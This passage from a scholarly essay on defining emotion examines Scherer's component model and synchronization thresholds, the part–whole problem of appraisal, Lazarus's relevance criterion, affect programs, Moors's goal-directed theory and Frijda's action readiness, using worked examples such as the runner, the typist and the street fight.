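The largest possible distance on this scale is 28, so affect dispositions are about as unlike fear and anger as the features allow. Preferences and attitudes are also far away. The problem is that interpersonal stances, which Scherer says are not emotions, are closer to utilitarian emotions than aesthetic emotions are. Any cut-off that counts awe as an emotion would therefore also count the receptionist's icy politeness as one. Squaring the differences before adding them gives large differences more weight but doesn't change the order.

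Starting from aesthetic emotions gives no better result. The same sum puts them at a distance of 9 from stances, 11 from moods, 12 from preferences and 13 from utilitarian emotions. With equal weights, then, an aesthetic emotion such as awe is slightly closer to a preference, such as a dislike of coriander, than to a utilitarian emotion such as fear.

The two-point gap between stances and aesthetic emotions is small, and some of the ratings behind it are questionable. Scherer rates the event focus of stances as high because meeting a certain person often triggers them. But he also says that strategic intentions do much to shape them, and his definition of event focus contrasts event-focused states with those that result from a strategic decision. Lowering this rating from high to low would put stances at 13, level with aesthetic emotions. Scherer's rating of the intensity of aesthetic emotions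 as low to medium is also doubtful, since his examples include ecstasy and rapture. Raising it to high would reduce their distance to 11.5, still slightly greater than the distance his ratings give for stances.

### The 2022 version

Scherer's 2022 table has 12 features, which now include all five components. Action tendencies, physiological responses, motor expression and feeling each have a row, and a single row for appraisal replaces the separate rows for two kinds of appraisal. Scherer also added features for putting the state into words and for the potential to regulate it. The ratings run from absent to strong, and many are ranges. The table covers only five types of state, as the original 2000 version did. Preferences and aesthetic emotions no longer have separate profiles, and "awestruck" appears among the emotions next to "angry" and "fearful". Loving is still classed as an attitude.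 Scherer offers the table as a sketch of a cluster definition, which lists typical features without requiring all of them.

Because all emotions now share a single profile, stances can't be compared separately with aesthetic emotions. If we take the midpoint of each range and repeat the sum, moods and stances are both 13.5 from emotions, attitudes are 19 and dispositions are 24.5. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because both the features and the scale have changed, but dispositions are again the furthest away and attitudes the next. A drawback of combining fear and awe in one profile is that the action tendencies of emotions now range from weak to strong. Those of stances are medium, so a cold stance may involve a stronger urge to act than some emotions do.

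Scherer also changed his mind about stances. In 2005 he rated their event focus as high and their rapidity of change as very high, but in 2022 he rated both as weak. If both ratings had been low in the 2005 table, the distance between stances and utilitarian emotions would have been 16, which is greater than the distance for aesthetic emotions or moods. The awkward result therefore depends on two ratings he has since changed, so it no longer counts against his classification. But the change also shows that one expert's ratings of the same state can shift by more than the distance between an emotion and a state that is not an emotion.

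### Weights and thresholds

In *What is a definition of emotion?* (2007), a reply to Scherer, the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein argued that researchers need only a working definition that roughly demarcates emotions, and that a precise definition is not possible before the research has been done. The profiles are good enough for that, since a researcher looking for clear cases can use them to choose fear of a bear over a dislike of coriander or an anxious temperament. Stances, moods and awe are harder to classify because each is close to ordinary emotions on some features and far from them on others. To classify them, someone has to specify how much weight each feature gets and how close to ordinary emotions a state must be to qualify.

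Scherer would probably reply that the features were never meant to count equally. In the 2005 paper he calls synchronization "one of the most important design features of emotion", and later a "necessary criterion". Giving it more weight does help, since he rates it as medium to high for aesthetic emotions and only low for stances. If synchronization counts *w* times as much as each other feature, stances are at a distance of 8 + 3*w* from utilitarian emotions, and aesthetic emotions are at 11.5 + 1.5*w*. Aesthetic emotions are therefore closer once *w* exceeds 7/3, or about 2.3.

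Synchronization may well deserve that much weight, but the argument for it has to come from outside the table. Choosing 2.3 because it ranks awe and politeness in the right order would assume the classification that the features were supposed to support. A weight also doesn't set a cut-off. If synchronization counts three times as much as the other features, aesthetic emotions score 16 and stances 17, but that difference is no reason to draw the boundary of emotion between them.

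Scherer could drop the distances and use synchronization as a test that every emotion has to pass. In his 2005 ratings, this test separates emotions from everything else, since both types of emotion are rated at least medium to high and all the other states are rated low or very low. Duration is the only other feature that separates them as well, but it is a poor test because reactions that aren't emotions, such as sneezes, are also short. The features other than synchronization would then describe what emotions are typically like but would not help decide what counts as one. But synchronization comes in degrees, so the test needs a threshold, and Scherer lists "the criterion for a sufficient level of response synchronization" among the conceptual problems he has not solved.

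## One component, the whole episode, or the coordination among components

We can use synchronization to decide what counts as an emotion only if coordination among components makes something an emotion, and many theorists think it doesn't. Some identify the emotion with one component, such as the feeling, and treat the others as its causes or effects. Others identify it with the whole episode. Scherer argues that an episode is an emotion because of how its components change together.

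Theorists who give these different answers can agree about what happened to each component and still disagree about when an emotion ended. For example, a driver narrowly avoids a crash. For a few seconds he sees that he is in danger, his heart pounds, he wants to swerve, his face tightens and he feels terrified. Ten minutes later he is joking about it at a petrol station, but his heart is still racing and his hands shake. If fear is a feeling, it ended when he stopped feeling terrified. If it is a bodily change, as Watson thought, he is still afraid while he jokes. If it is the whole episode, the theorist has to specify whether it ends when the first component stops or when the last one does. If it depends on coordination, it ended when his bodily responses were no longer coordinated with his judgement of the danger.

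### The problem of parts

Prinz (2004), in *Gut Reactions*, calls this the Problem of Parts. In his example, someone who wins a coveted prize realises that they have won, flushes and grins, wants to leap in the air, sees new possibilities everywhere and feels a glow. Prinz asks which of these the word "elation" refers to, and whether the elation would survive if we took one away. He finds that every obvious part has had a theorist who considered it the essential one. Even the changes in attention and memory have supporters, such as Keith Oatley and Philip Johnson-Laird, who identified anger, anxiety, happiness and sadness with different modes of mental processing.

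Imagining an emotion with one part removed does not settle the matter, because people imagine different results. James thought nothing would remain of an emotion without its bodily feelings, but most of Díaz's participants disagreed. Prinz mentions a survey by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp in which almost every group ranked feelings as most important, but a group of philosophy students chose thoughts.

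A theorist can avoid choosing among components by including them all, but then has to explain how so many parts form one thing. Prinz calls this the Problem of Plenty. He thinks the neatest solution is to treat the parts as aspects of a single state. Aristotle described anger as a distressing desire for revenge. Such a desire is both a feeling and an urge to act, so the theorist doesn't have to explain what joins them.

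A theory that divides emotions into separable components needs to explain what joins them. In an experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, participants received an injection of adrenaline that they believed was a vitamin. Those who did not know that it would make their hearts race tended to become annoyed around an actor who pretended to be annoyed, and amused around one who acted playful. Those who expected the effects showed little emotion in either situation. Schachter and Singer concluded that an emotion consists of bodily arousal and an interpretation of it. In their theory, a person joins the two by believing that the situation caused the arousal.

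Other theorists organise the components around a central one. Lazarus, an appraisal theorist, chose appraisal, and Frijda chose action tendencies. As Prinz points out, this brings back the Problem of Parts, because the theorist again has to justify favouring one component. Prinz's own solution is that emotions are fairly simple states, with many effects but few parts. He takes them to be perceptions of bodily changes that also represent how the person stands in relation to the world, for example that the person is in danger.

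### Is the choice arbitrary?

Moors thinks it is arbitrary to identify emotion with one component rather than another, and that choosing the entire set is no better. She suspects this is why theorists agree so little. Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, makes a similar point about where an emotion begins. A person walking along in a daydream notices something new. Their heart slows, their eyes widen, they stop what they were doing, and their experience changes. Ellsworth already calls this an emotional experience, but accepts that others may call it a state that comes before emotion. She considers the choice an "arbitrary semantic preference" that no experiment could settle.

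They are right that no further measurement of the driver would reveal which part of the episode was the fear. But there can be good reasons to choose one definition even when no observation settles the choice. Doctors define influenza by the viral infection, not by the fever, because the infection explains the fever, the cough and how the illness spreads. If one component of an emotion explained the others equally well, that would be a reason to define emotion by it. Disagreement among theorists does not rule this out, since they may not know enough yet.

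Moors proposes studying emotional episodes, starting with those that laypeople consider emotional, instead of asking what the emotion is. This avoids choosing among the components but postpones the demarcation problem, because it leaves open which episodes belong in the set. Moors also does not think the components all have the same role, since on her account appraisal sets off the others. That would make appraisal the obvious candidate for the component that explains the rest, but theorists have wanted it to be both the cause of the emotion and a part of it.

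### Can appraisal cause an emotion and be part of it?

According to Moors, Lazarus insisted that appraisal is part of an emotion and also causes it. But if fear consists of all five components and appraisal causes fear, then appraisal would have to cause every part of fear, including itself. Moors calls this the problem of part–whole causation.

One way out is to remove appraisal from the emotion. Prinz believes this was Lazarus's position all along, since Lazarus defined emotions as "psychophysiological reactions" to appraisals. Prinz borrows a comparison from the philosopher Robert Gordon. A burn that looks like a sunburn is not one unless the sun caused it, yet the sun is not part of the burn. Appraisal could likewise be essential to every emotion without being part of any. The drawback is that people usually keep appraising the situation while they are afraid. The driver sensed danger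 throughout his terror, but on this view that sense merely accompanied his fear.

Another solution is to treat appraisal as part of the emotion but as a cause of only the other parts. In *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors describes appraisal as driving changes in action tendencies, bodily responses and behaviour, parts of which then enter consciousness as feeling. Similarly, the first domino in a row belongs to the row and knocks over all the others, but not itself. "Appraisal causes emotion" would then be shorthand for "the first part of an emotion causes the later parts".

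This removes the contradiction, but some appraisal theorists cannot accept it as it stands. They hold that appraisal produces fear, and that fear then produces the urge to flee, the racing heart and the frightened face. If fear is all five components together, it cannot come between one of them and the other four. Moors sees two ways to save their idea. Fear could be a single component, such as a general tendency to withdraw, which produces the rest. That returns to the one-component answer. Or the step between appraisal and the other components could be detecting which emotion is at stake, rather than the emotion itself. But no fear exists yet at that point, so it is hard to see what the person detects apart from the danger, and detecting danger is appraisal again.

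Ellsworth replies that an ingredient can also be a cause. Water causes a seed to become a plant and is also an essential component of the plant. The comparison works because the water is there before the plant and later becomes part of it. An appraisal could also be both cause and component if it came before the emotion and then continued into it. However, Ellsworth thinks that appraisals already involve bodily and neural changes, so a change in appraisal is itself an emotional change. If an appraisal is the first moment of an emotion, it cannot have caused that moment, although it can cause the next one. Ellsworth herself doubts that the question of cause makes sense when all the components keep influencing one another.

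The problem is therefore real for anyone who holds that appraisal is part of an emotion and also causes the whole of it, but not for someone who holds only that early parts of an emotion cause later ones. Theorists do not always make clear which view they hold. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2018), for example, write that appraisal can be considered "constitutive for the unfolding" of changes in the other components, a phrase that could describe either a part or a cause.

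### What "all or most" implies

Scherer counts an episode as an emotion only if it involves coordinated changes in "all or most of the five organismic subsystems", made in response to the organism's judgement that an event matters to its major concerns. He does not specify how many subsystems count as "most". The natural minimum is three, since that is more than half of five, but a stricter reader might require four, which would exclude episodes in which only three subsystems change.

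| Minimum number of components that change | Combinations that qualify | Qualifying combinations that lack a given component | Fewest components that two emotions can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 | 5 | 1 |
| Four | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Five | 1 | 0 | 5 |

If any three of the five components are enough for an emotion, 16 combinations qualify. Ten have three components, five have four and one has all five. Each component is missing from five of these combinations, so none is necessary. Any two emotions must share at least one component, because each has at least three of the five, but three emotions may have no component in common. One might consist of appraisal, bodily change and feeling, another of feeling, expression and an action tendency, and a third of appraisal, bodily change and an action tendency. The first two share only feeling, which the third lacks.

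If the minimum is four of the five components, each emotion lacks at most one. Any two emotions then share at least three components, and it takes five emotions, each lacking a different component, for no component to be common to all of them. No component is necessary on this reading either, but emotions resemble one another much more closely.

This calculation treats appraisal like any other component, but Scherer's definition also requires the changes to be a response to an evaluation. If that evaluation counts as a change in the subsystem for information processing, which seems natural, appraisal is always present. The number of qualifying combinations then falls from 16 to 11 on the looser reading and from six to five on the stricter one. On the looser reading, two emotions might share only appraisal, if one adds bodily change and an action tendency and the other adds expression and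 feeling. The definition therefore makes appraisal necessary and each of the other four components dispensable, although it seems to give all five equal status.

Scherer's later definition with Mulligan is narrower in some ways. He quotes it in *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*, an interview by Scarantino (2015). An appraisal must trigger and guide the emotion, and the emotion must contain bodily changes, such as arousal or expression, "that are felt". Appraisal and feeling are therefore necessary, along with either arousal or expression, so only six of the 16 combinations qualify. The joint definition excludes a case that Scherer's own could count as an emotion, in which a person has an appraisal, a racing heart and an urge to flee but no feeling.

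Counting components also requires a rule for when a component has changed. Scherer argued in 2022 that all the components are always active to some degree, so the rule has to consider how far each one moves from its usual level. Suppose that a person's appraisal, feeling, heart rate, urge to act and facial activity are 3, 2.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 standard deviations above normal. With a cut-off of one standard deviation, three components have changed, and the episode qualifies if three are enough. With a cut-off of two, only two have changed, so it does not qualify. With a cut-off of half a standard deviation, four have changed, which meets even the stricter reading of "most". Falls should presumably count as well as rises, since the heart slows when a person notices something new.

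Moors argues that any such threshold depends partly on a choice that researchers cannot test. Scherer is more hopeful. In the interview he says that the field lacks the statistical tools to measure how synchronized the subsystems are, and that such tools are essential for determining the level at which an emotion begins. Better tools would show that one episode is more synchronized than another, but they would reveal a natural threshold only if most episodes were either highly synchronized or hardly synchronized at all, with few in between. If synchronization varies smoothly across episodes, Moors is right that researchers have to choose where to set the threshold.

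### Physical exertion and startle

Several components can change at once without being synchronized. A woman who climbs the stairs while working out her share of a restaurant bill and smiling at a neighbour has changes in three subsystems, but the changes have separate causes and follow separate courses. Scherer's definition rightly excludes this case because it requires the changes to be synchronized.

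A runner sprinting up a hill is a harder case. As the slope gets steeper, the runner's heart speeds up, the face contorts, and the sense of effort and the urge to stop grow, while the runner keeps judging how far it is to the top. When the slope eases, all of these ease together. This may well be closer coordination than most episodes of sadness involve, so synchronization is not sufficient for emotion. Moors makes a related point about narrower features of the components. Judging that something is in the way, wanting to overcome it and furrowing the brow may go together in mere effort as well as in anger.

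Scherer can reply that, by his definition, the synchronization in an emotion is "driven by appraisal", whereas muscular work drives most of the changes in the runner. A lifeguard is harder to exclude. She sees a swimmer in trouble, judges that this matters a great deal, and swims out, calm from long practice. Her evaluation sets off everything that follows, and her heart, breathing, attention and movements work together. To deny that she is having an emotion, Scherer would have to argue that her evaluation changed her body only by making her swim. One could check whether her heart sped up before her muscles did any work, but athletes' hearts often speed up before a race, and it is not obvious whether that is nerves or preparation.

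Requiring appraisal to drive the changes also excludes some states that look like emotions. Moors notes that direct brain stimulation and imitation may produce the other components without appraisal. Suppose that a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain, and the patient feels dread, has a racing heart and wants to flee. Scherer could say that the patient has evaluated an internal event, since he counts sudden physiological changes as events that can bring on emotion. But if the electrode produces the dread directly, no evaluation came first. Scherer would then have to say that the patient's state is not an emotion, just as a burn from a sunlamp is not a sunburn, even though the two differ only in their cause. That position is consistent, but the patient would probably disagree with it.

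The startle reflex is another highly coordinated reaction. At a sudden bang, a person blinks, hunches their shoulders, breaks off what they were doing and feels a jolt, all in well under a second. Moors reports that startle is usually excluded because it bypasses evaluation, but Scherer's broad view of appraisal makes this hard for him to maintain. In the interview he says that appraisal can take place in low-level neural circuits, largely fixed by genes, that match input against templates. He also lists novelty, including abrupt onset, among the things that appraisal checks. A circuit that detects a sudden loud noise seems to perform this check.

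Scherer could answer that detecting an abrupt noise is not the same as evaluating it as relevant to a major concern, in which case the relevance requirement excludes startle. He could also appeal to his view that the evolution of emotions loosened the fixed link between a type of stimulus and a response, which let animals adjust their behavior as they re-evaluated the situation. The link in startle is still largely fixed. This is a good reason to separate startle from fear, but it concerns flexibility rather than synchronization, and the startle reflex may be as well synchronized as any emotion.

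### Quiet regret and long grief

Synchronization may not be necessary for emotion either. A retired teacher remembers a job abroad that he turned down thirty years ago and wishes he had taken it. The thought hurts, but his pulse, posture and face stay as they were. His appraisal and his feeling have changed. If his wish counts as an action tendency, three of the five components have changed, which is enough for an emotion on the looser reading of "most" but not on the stricter one. It would be an odd action tendency, though, because he can no longer act on it. If it does not count, only two components have changed, and he has no emotion on either reading.

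Scherer could predict that sensitive instruments would detect small changes in the teacher's body or face. If they detected none, he would have to call the regret an unpleasant thought rather than an emotion. Someone who thinks emotions are responses that prepare a person for action may not mind this. Most people would still say that the teacher regrets his decision and that regret is an emotion, so the definition would depart from ordinary usage.

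Long grief is a difficult case for Scherer because he expects emotions to be brief. In the interview he adds that each subsystem has its own functions and needs to return to its baseline. A widow may grieve for a year, during which she sleeps, goes to work and sometimes laughs at a film. Scherer could treat her grief as a disposition that makes short emotions more likely, such as the pang she feels when she finds her husband's glasses. This fits the common experience that grief comes in waves. But Scherer says that grief functions to allow time to recover and reorient, and the whole year serves that function more than any one pang does.

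### Weak coherence among components

Attempts to measure the coordination have had disappointing results. Moors cites several studies that found discordance among the components of basic emotions, and Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, conclude that there is little experimental evidence that feelings and autonomic responses, such as heart rate, go together. They add that earlier studies mostly examined one measure at a time or analysed feelings and bodily responses separately, which could hide a pattern across several measures. Coherence also differs between pairs of components, according to *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*. One explanation, described in *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being*, is that a fast automatic system and a slower reflective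 one are each coherent but only loosely connected. Weak coherence between feeling and bodily change would not refute Scherer, since nine of his 16 combinations do not include both. If coherence is weak in general, however, he must either accept that many episodes of what people call fear are not emotions, or lower the threshold and risk counting moods and interpersonal stances as emotions. Defenders of coherence reply that emotions in the laboratory are often too weak to show it, or that people regulate them. That may be true, but testing it requires a way to identify strong emotions without relying on synchronization.

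### Components that cause one another

How well the components should cohere depends on what connects them. Some researchers treat an emotion as a hidden cause of its components, as an infection causes a fever and a cough. Others treat it as a consequence of its components, as social status results from income, education and occupation. Lange and colleagues (2020), in *Toward an Integrative Psychometric Model of Emotions*, argue that neither model meets three requirements: identifying distinct emotions, allowing emotions to vary between people and within one person, and including causal relations among the components. They propose a network model, in which an emotion is a system of components that affect one another directly.

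The hidden-cause model and the network model predict different results if someone interferes with one component. Suppose a drug slows a frightened man's heart. If a hidden cause produces each component separately, his appraisal of the danger and his urge to flee should stay the same. In a network, they may weaken if his pounding heart had been adding to his sense of danger. The network model also avoids the part–whole problem, because no component has to cause the whole emotion. Appraisal can speed up the heart, and the faster heart can then strengthen the appraisal.

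Scherer's theory also includes this kind of feedback, but gives appraisal a special position. In Sander's summary, appraisal determines the changes in the other four components, and feeling integrates the activity of the rest. That makes seven of the twenty possible one-way links between five components, four from appraisal to the others and three more into feeling from bodily change, action tendency and expression. A network theorist can leave it to research to establish which of the twenty exist and how strong they are. On this view, an emotion need not start with an appraisal, so the patient with the electrode could have one.

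The three requirements do not include distinguishing emotions from other states, and the network model does little to help with this. The runner's components also affect one another. Breathlessness adds to the sense of effort, which strengthens the urge to stop, and the top of the hill starts to look further away. To exclude the runner, a network theorist would have to specify which links are distinctive of emotion, or what must activate the network. Scherer can at least say that the hill, not an appraisal, is making the runner's heart race.

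## Appraisal of relevance as the defining mark

If the runner's racing heart is excluded from emotion because a hill caused it, then perhaps an episode's cause makes it emotional, regardless of how closely its components are coordinated. Lazarus held that the cause must be an appraisal that something the person cares about is at stake, while Tomkins and Ekman held that it must be an inherited program in the brain.

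### Something at stake

Lazarus (1991), in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, argues that appraisal is necessary and sufficient to cause an emotion. He distinguishes appraisal from knowledge, which consists of beliefs about how the world works and what is happening. A man may know that share prices have fallen by a tenth and feel nothing. If his pension is invested in shares, he may also evaluate what the fall means for him, and then he worries. Lazarus thinks that a person with nothing to gain or lose has no emotion. Moors adds that, for such theorists, the goal at stake must also rank high enough among the person's goals. The criterion assumes only that appraisal causes emotion, so it does not depend on solving the part–whole problem.

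Appraisal theorists disagree about what people evaluate, but most of their lists include the same five criteria. Goal relevance is how much an event affects something the person cares about, and goal congruence is whether it helps or hinders. Expectedness is how far the person anticipated it. Control is whether the person can do anything about it, and agency is who or what caused it.

*The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019) describes a party at which you overhear two friends saying unpleasant things about you. More than 3,000 working adults in different countries chose from a list what they would feel, and many chose more than one emotion. Anger was the most common choice (42.8%), followed by sadness (38.3%), contempt (23.8%) and good humour (14.2%). To see how one event could produce such different responses, suppose two guests, Ruth and Martin, overhear the same remarks about them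 both.

| Criterion | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | High, because she values the friendship | High, for the same reason |
| Goal congruence | Low, because she wants their respect | Low, for the same reason |
| Expectedness | She had no idea | He had half expected it for months |
| Agency | She blames the friends, who could have kept quiet | He thinks the three of them have drifted apart, and blames nobody |
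| Control | High, because she can confront them | Low, because nothing he says will bring the friendship back |
| Result | Anger | Sadness |

These results follow the scheme in Smith and Lazarus's *Emotion and Adaptation*, which traces both anger and sadness to an event that matters to the person and is unwelcome. The person feels anger if the event is also someone else's fault, and sadness if they have little power to put things right and little hope that things will improve. Blame here means more than causing the harm. An official who says "I'm sorry, it's my job" admits to causing the harm but hopes to avoid the blame and the anger that comes with it.

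Only goal relevance helps determine whether Ruth and Martin have an emotion, while the other criteria help determine which one. A third guest might find similar remarks about himself unwelcome, unexpected and entirely the speakers' fault, but not care what these people think. Smith and Lazarus would expect him to be indifferent. The survey can't show how common his reaction is, because respondents had to pick emotions from a list. They were also imagining the event, so their answers may partly reflect shared ideas about how people react to gossip.

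### Affect programs

According to Moors, Tomkins defines emotions as affect programs, while Ekman defines them as the episodes these programs cause. On both views, each program has a function: fear protects, anger removes obstacles, disgust prevents poisoning, and sadness helps people let go of goals they can't reach. Tomkins thought certain stimuli, such as loud noises, could set off a program directly. Ekman usually placed an appraisal between the stimulus and the program, which explains why the same noise may frighten one person and not another. Emotions without a program of their own are mixtures or elaborations of those that have one.

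This criterion seems to give a sharp boundary, because a program either runs or does not. But people also inherit brain mechanisms for hunger and sneezing, so the theorist has to explain what makes a program an affect program. If an affect program is defined as one that produces an emotion, the definition is circular.

It is also uncertain whether the programs exist. Moors concludes from several reviews and meta-analyses that the evidence for them is weak or absent, while defenders of the programs read the same literature more favourably. Indirect evidence would not settle the matter. If people everywhere frowned when angry, an inherited program could explain it, but people might also frown because they face similar obstacles and learn similar responses. Some theorists have extended the original list of six basic emotions to include pride, shame, awe and love, but nobody can check whether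 these belong on it without an independent way to detect a program.

### The typing error

A typist writes "teh", notices the mistake and corrects it. The error matters to her a little because she wants the word to be right. It is also unwelcome, her own doing and easy to fix. Like the person groping for soap in the shower, she has appraised an event as relevant to a goal and responded to it, apparently without emotion. Smith and Lazarus trace guilt to an event that matters, is unwelcome and is one's own fault, which seems to describe the typing error exactly. They could say that the typist knows she caused the error but doesn't blame herself. Presumably that is because the error is so unimportant, so the criterion needs a threshold of importance.

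How much an event affects a goal has to count, as well as how important the goal is. Suppose the typist is applying for a job she badly wants. Correct spelling now serves one of her main goals, but she still corrects "teh" without emotion. One simple way to include both factors is to multiply them. If she values the job at 100 and a typing error left in the letter would cut her chance of getting it by one percentage point, the error has an importance of 1. Missing the interview might cut her chance by 40 points, which gives an importance of 40.

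The numbers are invented, but any such measure produces a continuous scale, and nothing in the scale favours a cut-off of 5 over 10. Lisa Feldman Barrett, another critic of the classic theories, objects that every action is relevant to some goal, since the body would otherwise be wasting energy. Moors, in *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, answers that relevance comes in degrees, and that people regard episodes as more emotional the more relevant they are. A theorist can therefore say that losing a friend is more emotional than losing the soap, but still has no basis for calling the loss of the soap unemotional.

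An arbitrary boundary can still be useful. Meteorologists call a tropical storm a hurricane once its sustained winds reach about 119 kilometres per hour, although nothing special happens at that speed. But Lazarus wrote that there is "a world of difference" between what is emotional and what is not, and that emotion is a special system with its own rules. To support that, he would need evidence that responses change abruptly at some level of importance. For example, events below that level might hardly affect attention and heart rate, while those just above it affect both strongly.

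### Sudden fear and sad music

The typing error suggests that an appraisal of relevance is not sufficient for emotion. Other cases test whether it is necessary, such as a walker who jumps back in fright from a coiled rope before realising what it is. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux described a fast route in the brain that could explain this reaction. It carries sensory signals from the thalamus to the amygdala, a structure involved in detecting danger, without passing through the cortex. LeDoux concluded that the brain can process emotional significance without cognition. Lazarus replied that working out something's significance is appraisal, even if the brain does it crudely and in a fraction of a second. He suspected that automatic appraisals dominate much of emotional life.

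The reply is reasonable, but it leaves Lazarus with a very broad notion of appraisal. Elsewhere in the same article, he considers birds that recognise danger by inborn triggers, and says it seems most sensible to limit appraisal to learned evaluations. If some human fears also have inborn triggers, he must either drop that limit or accept fear without appraisal. He could argue that fears that look inborn are often learned. In one line of experiments, infants who had to cross a sheet of glass over an apparent drop showed fear only once they had begun to crawl. This suggests that fear of heights depends on experience, but it does not show that every fear does.

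Drugs raise a similar difficulty, because cocaine seems to produce euphoria by acting directly on the brain. Lazarus suggests that it makes people feel energetic, powerful and secure, and that they are euphoric because they appraise their situation in that light. He holds that drug effects would count against his view only if someone showed that a drug changed a person's mood without any appraisal in between. But he also believes that people appraise their situation continually unless they are unconscious, as under surgical anaesthesia. If so, no one could find a conscious person whose mood changed while no appraisal was going on, and his claim would be very hard to test.

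Sad music is a more ordinary problem for the criterion. A woman listening to a slow movement for strings feels sad and begins to cry, although she has lost nothing and the music has no bearing on her plans. It may remind her of a loss or lead her to imagine one, and Smith and Lazarus accept that purely imaginary events can produce mild emotions. That probably explains some listeners' tears. But another listener may have no such thoughts and may simply pick up the mood of the slow, drooping music, as people catch a mood from someone's tone of voice. A defender of the criterion could say that this listener only hears sadness in the music and is not really sad, though she might disagree.

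According to Moors, most appraisal theorists do not regard appraisal as a necessary cause of the other components. They can still hold that appraisal causes nearly all emotions. But if they define an emotion as an episode caused by an appraisal of relevance, they must accept that the remaining cases are not emotions.

### Ordinary goal-directed action

Moors has a further objection, which would apply even if every emotion began with an appraisal of relevance. She distinguishes two processes that can produce behaviour. In a stimulus-driven process, features of the situation trigger a response that heredity or learning has tied to them. In a goal-directed process, a person compares the expected utilities of the available actions. An action's expected utility is the sum of *p* × *v* over its possible outcomes, where *p* is how likely the person thinks an outcome is and *v* is how much they value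 it. The action with the highest expected utility becomes the action tendency. Moors thinks this comparison is usually unconscious and can be very fast.

The process forms part of a cycle. If a colleague insults you, you detect a mismatch between the insult and your goal of being respected at work, and you acquire a second goal of reducing the mismatch. You could shout, make a joke or walk away. You could also stop caring about respect at work, or decide that the insult was a cry for attention. You take whichever option has the highest utility, and its result becomes the starting point for the next cycle. The typist goes through the same steps. She detects a mismatch between "teh" and the word she wanted, and presses the backspace key because that is the best way to remove the mismatch.

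If Moors is right, both episodes begin with the same kind of evaluation and continue by the same process. The insult matters more, but she sees no reason why a different mechanism should handle high-value goals. She accepts that relevance matches how ordinary people rank episodes as more or less emotional. But a scientific category should also let researchers generalise from some members to others. "Diamond" does this well because all diamonds are the same mineral, whereas "jade" covers two different minerals. Moors thinks importance is too superficial to support such generalisations, which is one of her reasons for denying that emotion is a scientific category.

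Most appraisal theorists instead think that a pattern of appraisals triggers a fixed emotional tendency, which planning and regulation then adjust. Moors compares the two views using the example of a street fight. One fighter thinks she is stronger than her opponent, while the other has noticed an escape route. Both appraise the situation as unwelcome, unexpected, caused by someone else and easy to control, so standard appraisal theory predicts that both will tend to fight. Suppose that each values getting away unhurt at 10 and cares about nothing else. If the first sees an 80% chance of this by fighting and 30% by fleeing, her expected utilities are 8 and 3, so she fights. If the other sees a 30% chance by fighting and 90% by fleeing, hers are 3 and 9, so she flees.

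Appraisal theorists can reply that the second fighter first has an urge to fight, which she then overrides. This is testable in principle. Moors suggests looking for very early action tendencies, for instance by stimulating the brain and measuring the muscle response. In 2017 she knew of few studies that had compared the two accounts directly.

Another reply is to describe the link more abstractly. Perhaps danger always produces a tendency to seek safety, and fleeing, fighting and freezing are different ways of seeking it. Moors answers that this comes close to saying that people who lack safety try to get it, which is already the first step of her cycle. The theory must still explain why one person flees and another fights. She is right that the abstract version predicts little about behaviour, though it would still help to distinguish fear from anger if the two produced different abstract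 tendencies.

After Moors defended her theory again in *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026), Stussi and colleagues, who take an appraisal approach, used the theory in *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes in Explaining the Effects of Emotion* (2026) to analyse how people decide to seek information. In *Kinds of Goal-Directed Processes and Kinds of Values* (2026), Pacherie proposed two types of goal-directed process, which might allow researchers to distinguish emotional from other behaviour. Scarantino was more critical, arguing in *Moors’ Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) that weighing costs and benefits cannot explain cases in which an emotion leaves someone unable to decide or persists against their better judgement. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* also concluded that these persistent emotions require two kinds of mechanism, although it accepted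 that emotional episodes involve decisions.

A traveller may know that flying is safer than driving and still be unable to bring himself to board the plane. In her 2017 article, Moors attributes some apparently irrational behaviour to outcomes so vivid that people overestimate their likelihood. On this account, the traveller may unconsciously expect a crash. But then he has two estimates of the same risk, one that he reports and another that keeps him off the plane, which is already close to the two mechanisms that her critics want.

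Even if a stimulus-driven process keeps the traveller at the gate, such processes are not unique to emotion. Moors points out that skilled typing also relies on them, because after enough practice each keystroke triggers the next. Her critics could define an emotional response as one that is stimulus-driven and occurs when a great deal is at stake. But then a driver who brakes at a red light out of habit would seem to be having an emotion, because his life depends on braking.

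## Action readiness as the defining mark

A driver who brakes at a red light out of habit can go on thinking about dinner, but the traveller who can't board the plane has an urge to stay on the ground that holds his attention and overrides his decision to fly. Frijda made such urges central to emotion. He used "action readiness" to mean being prepared, or unprepared, to engage with something in the environment. Readiness with a particular aim, such as getting away, is an action tendency.

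### From appraisal to readiness

In the interview *Nico Frijda* (Scarantino, 2014), Frijda said that hiding from the Nazis laid the basis for his interest in emotion, but that the main push came from falling in love at 18, just after the war. He was surprised to find that love was more a set of desires and inclinations to act than a feeling, beginning with the desire to be constantly with the person he loved.

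On Frijda's account, an emotion begins when a person appraises an event as bearing on something they care about. The appraisal changes what they are ready to do. Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014), in *Impulsive action*, give the example of seeing an attractive person on the other side of a fence. The attraction makes the observer ready to approach, and the fence becomes an obstacle. This readiness probably consists of preparation in the brain and muscles that is too weak to produce movement. It may grow into an action, or go no further than a frown or a daydream. It also isn't tied to one particular action, so a frightened person may run, hide or throw something in the pursuer's way.

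People are ready to do many things without emotion. Scarantino, in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, gives the example of his own tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants. For Frijda, a tendency becomes emotional only when it has control precedence, the power to interrupt other activities and take priority over them. Scarantino finds four features of control precedence in Frijda's 1986 book *The Emotions*. The tendency interrupts what the person is doing. It keeps them looking for a chance to act. It prepares body and mind for the action while crowding out other goals. Once they have started, it keeps them going despite interruptions, as when someone continues to reproach a partner who has already apologised.

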